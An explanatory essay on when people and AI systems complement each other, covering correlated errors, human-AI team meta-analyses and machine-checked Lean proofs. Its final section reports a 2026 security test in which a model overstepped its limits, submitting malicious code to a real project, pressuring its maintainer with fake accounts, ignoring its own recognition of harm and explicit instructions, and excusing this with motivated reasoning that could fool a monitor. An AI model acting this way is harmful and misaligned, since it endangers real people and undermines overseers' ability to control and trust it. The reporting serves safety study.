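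A machine can't catch a person's mistakes if it makes the same ones. Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 90% |
| They disagree | 18% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 10% |

If their errors are independent, the judges are right about 99 per cent of the time when they agree (81 cases out of 82), and their disagreements show which cases need another look. If their errors are identical, the second judge adds nothing. But disagreement doesn't reveal who is right, so the pair also needs a way to choose. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives two conditions for a useful team. The members must make different errors, and each must tend to be more accurate when more confident.

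*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) defines *complementarity* as a human–AI team outperforming either people or AI systems alone. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested for it using 4,800 images with added noise. People labeled each image and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, while convolutional networks gave a probability for every label. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each.

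The model estimated how strongly the two members' evidence was correlated. The correlation was about 0.7 for two people, 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks, and only about 0.4 for a person and a network. In this model, a mixed pair's accuracy increases with r, where

r² = (a_H² + a_M² − 2ρa_Ha_M) / (1 − ρ²).

Here a_H and a_M are the strengths of the person's and the machine's evidence, meaning how clearly it favours the right label relative to the noise in it, and ρ is the correlation. The same formula works for two people or two machines. Suppose a person working alone has a strength of 1. Adding an equally good person, with a correlation of 0.7, raises r to 1.08. Adding an equally good machine, with a correlation of 0.4, raises it to 1.20. But if the machine's evidence is only half as strong, r is 1.01, so a second person would help more. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that AlexNet,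 the weakest network they discuss, was not always a better partner than another person.

Doctors may benefit in a similar way. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups combining doctors and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because doctors and AI systems made systematically different errors. This advantage could shrink if machines' mistakes become more like people's, as a few recent models' mistakes on silhouettes already are. Using a second language model to check the first may not help much, because Goel and colleagues found that more capable models share more of their mistakes.

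### When a person makes the final choice

In the image experiment, a program combined the two opinions. In practice, a person usually sees the machine's advice and then decides, which often works less well. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, which, like Cohen's *d*, expresses a difference in standard deviations.

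Combinations of people and AI systems did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI system, the combination did better than the people alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the system was better, the combination did worse than the system alone (*g* = −0.54). Tasks that involved choosing between options showed losses on average. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, showed a small average gain, but there were too few experiments on them to rule out chance.

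Two tasks from one experiment show the contrast. In both tasks, participants came from the same pool, used the same interface and received equally accurate advice.

| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. That fits the bird results well, but the hotel review results have a simpler explanation. People judging the reviews were right 55 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, which is little better than chance. They had little to add to the machine's answer and would have done better to accept it every time.

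People also misjudge how much new information a machine's advice contains. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* separates the benefit of the new information an AI system gives a person from the harm of using its recommendation badly. If a person and a machine rely on the same evidence, their agreement is not independent confirmation. In the example of two judges with identical errors, someone who assumed their errors were independent would be about 99 per cent sure of any answer they agreed on, but the judges would be right only 90 per cent of the time.

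Neither explanations from the AI system nor confidence ratings made a significant difference across these experiments. Most of the experiments predate current language models. People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, so the results are better evidence about systems where a person decides than about teamwork in general. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI system in advance. They showed a gain on average, but with only four comparisons it could have been chance.

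### Answers that can be checked

We can check some answers without trusting whoever produced them. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is 8,051, whether the numbers came from a careful search or a lucky guess.

Mathematicians can now treat many proofs this way. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes how this works in Lean, where a proof is a piece of code. A small program checks that each step follows the rules of logic, and it can list every assumption the proof uses. If the proof doesn't rely on any unproved claims, it can be wrong only if the checker is wrong. OpenAI's 2026 proof that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up" under a smooth outside force has passed such a check. The proof is 166 pages long, and according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), nobody is known to have read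 all of it.

The checker can't verify that the formal statement means what people intended. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally writes "every even number above 2 that is also odd". No such numbers exist, so the statement is trivially true, and the checker would accept a very short proof of it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* warns that mismatches between the formal and intended statements are not rare. People still have to compare the two, but the formal statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

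Problem 728 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős shows why this comparison can be difficult. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle system produced a Lean proof that resolved it. But the problem's original wording was ambiguous, so the proof answers a stronger version that mathematicians take to be the intended question. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how the mathematician Sothanaphan later turned the Lean code into an ordinary argument that people could read.

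AI systems seem to have their own ways of proving things. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared human and AI proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results each one cited. AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled human proofs. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how far formal proofs use the available logical shortcuts, such as proving a general fact once and reusing it. AI-written proofs achieved 31 per cent of the possible shortening, compared with 73 per cent in a large library of human proofs. Repetition doesn't make a proof less valid, so neither difference is a reason to doubt the theorems.

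The differences matter more to someone who wants to build on a result. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compared public accounts of AI results on 11 mathematical problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. Programs scored each text's emphasis on six things. The table shows how far the AI texts scored above or below the human ones, in standard deviations of the human papers' scores.

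| Emphasis on | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Connecting different fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |
| Assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Questions for later research | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Methods | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |

A reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can ignore most of these differences, but a reader who hopes to use the method on another problem needs to know its assumptions and limits, which the AI texts emphasised less. Ding states that the comparison covers published writing, not how anyone reasoned. The evidence is also thin. Five of the 11 problems had only one human paper, so the variation among human papers on those problems could not be measured. When Ding analysed the five problems with complete AI texts, all six differences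 had the same direction, but five of the six intervals included zero.

Most decisions can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof. A doctor may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right, and some treatments are hard to reverse. Even a perfect check on the answer is not enough if the machine can do harm while reaching it.

### Judging an action and carrying it out

A security test in July 2026 showed this danger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The testers could easily check whether it succeeded. They had left its internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the test's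 limits in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, the model described the people it was targeting as part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the incident without internet access, starting from a summary of the model's work just before the attack. They edited the summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

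When given about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's limits. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even when given all 16 pieces. When the researchers also explicitly instructed it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where their own answers said that attacking would cause harm. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models.

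These replays were simulations, but suspecting this only weakly explains the behaviour of Mythos 5, because it had the same evidence when it answered that a real person would be harmed. It also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was not a real person. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

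Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", psychologists' term for arguing oneself into a convenient conclusion. They suspect that training favoured completing tasks, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. If they are right, the model resembled people in how it judged the attack and how it excused it, but neither resemblance made it safe. Testers who only asked for the model's opinion would have missed the problem. Reading its reasoning might not have helped either, since a monitor could have accepted the excuse.

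Newer Anthropic models did better in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 0.3 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer models also recognised far more often that the scenario was a test, a possibility that Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of runs. So Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary work, where a model has no reason to suspect a test.
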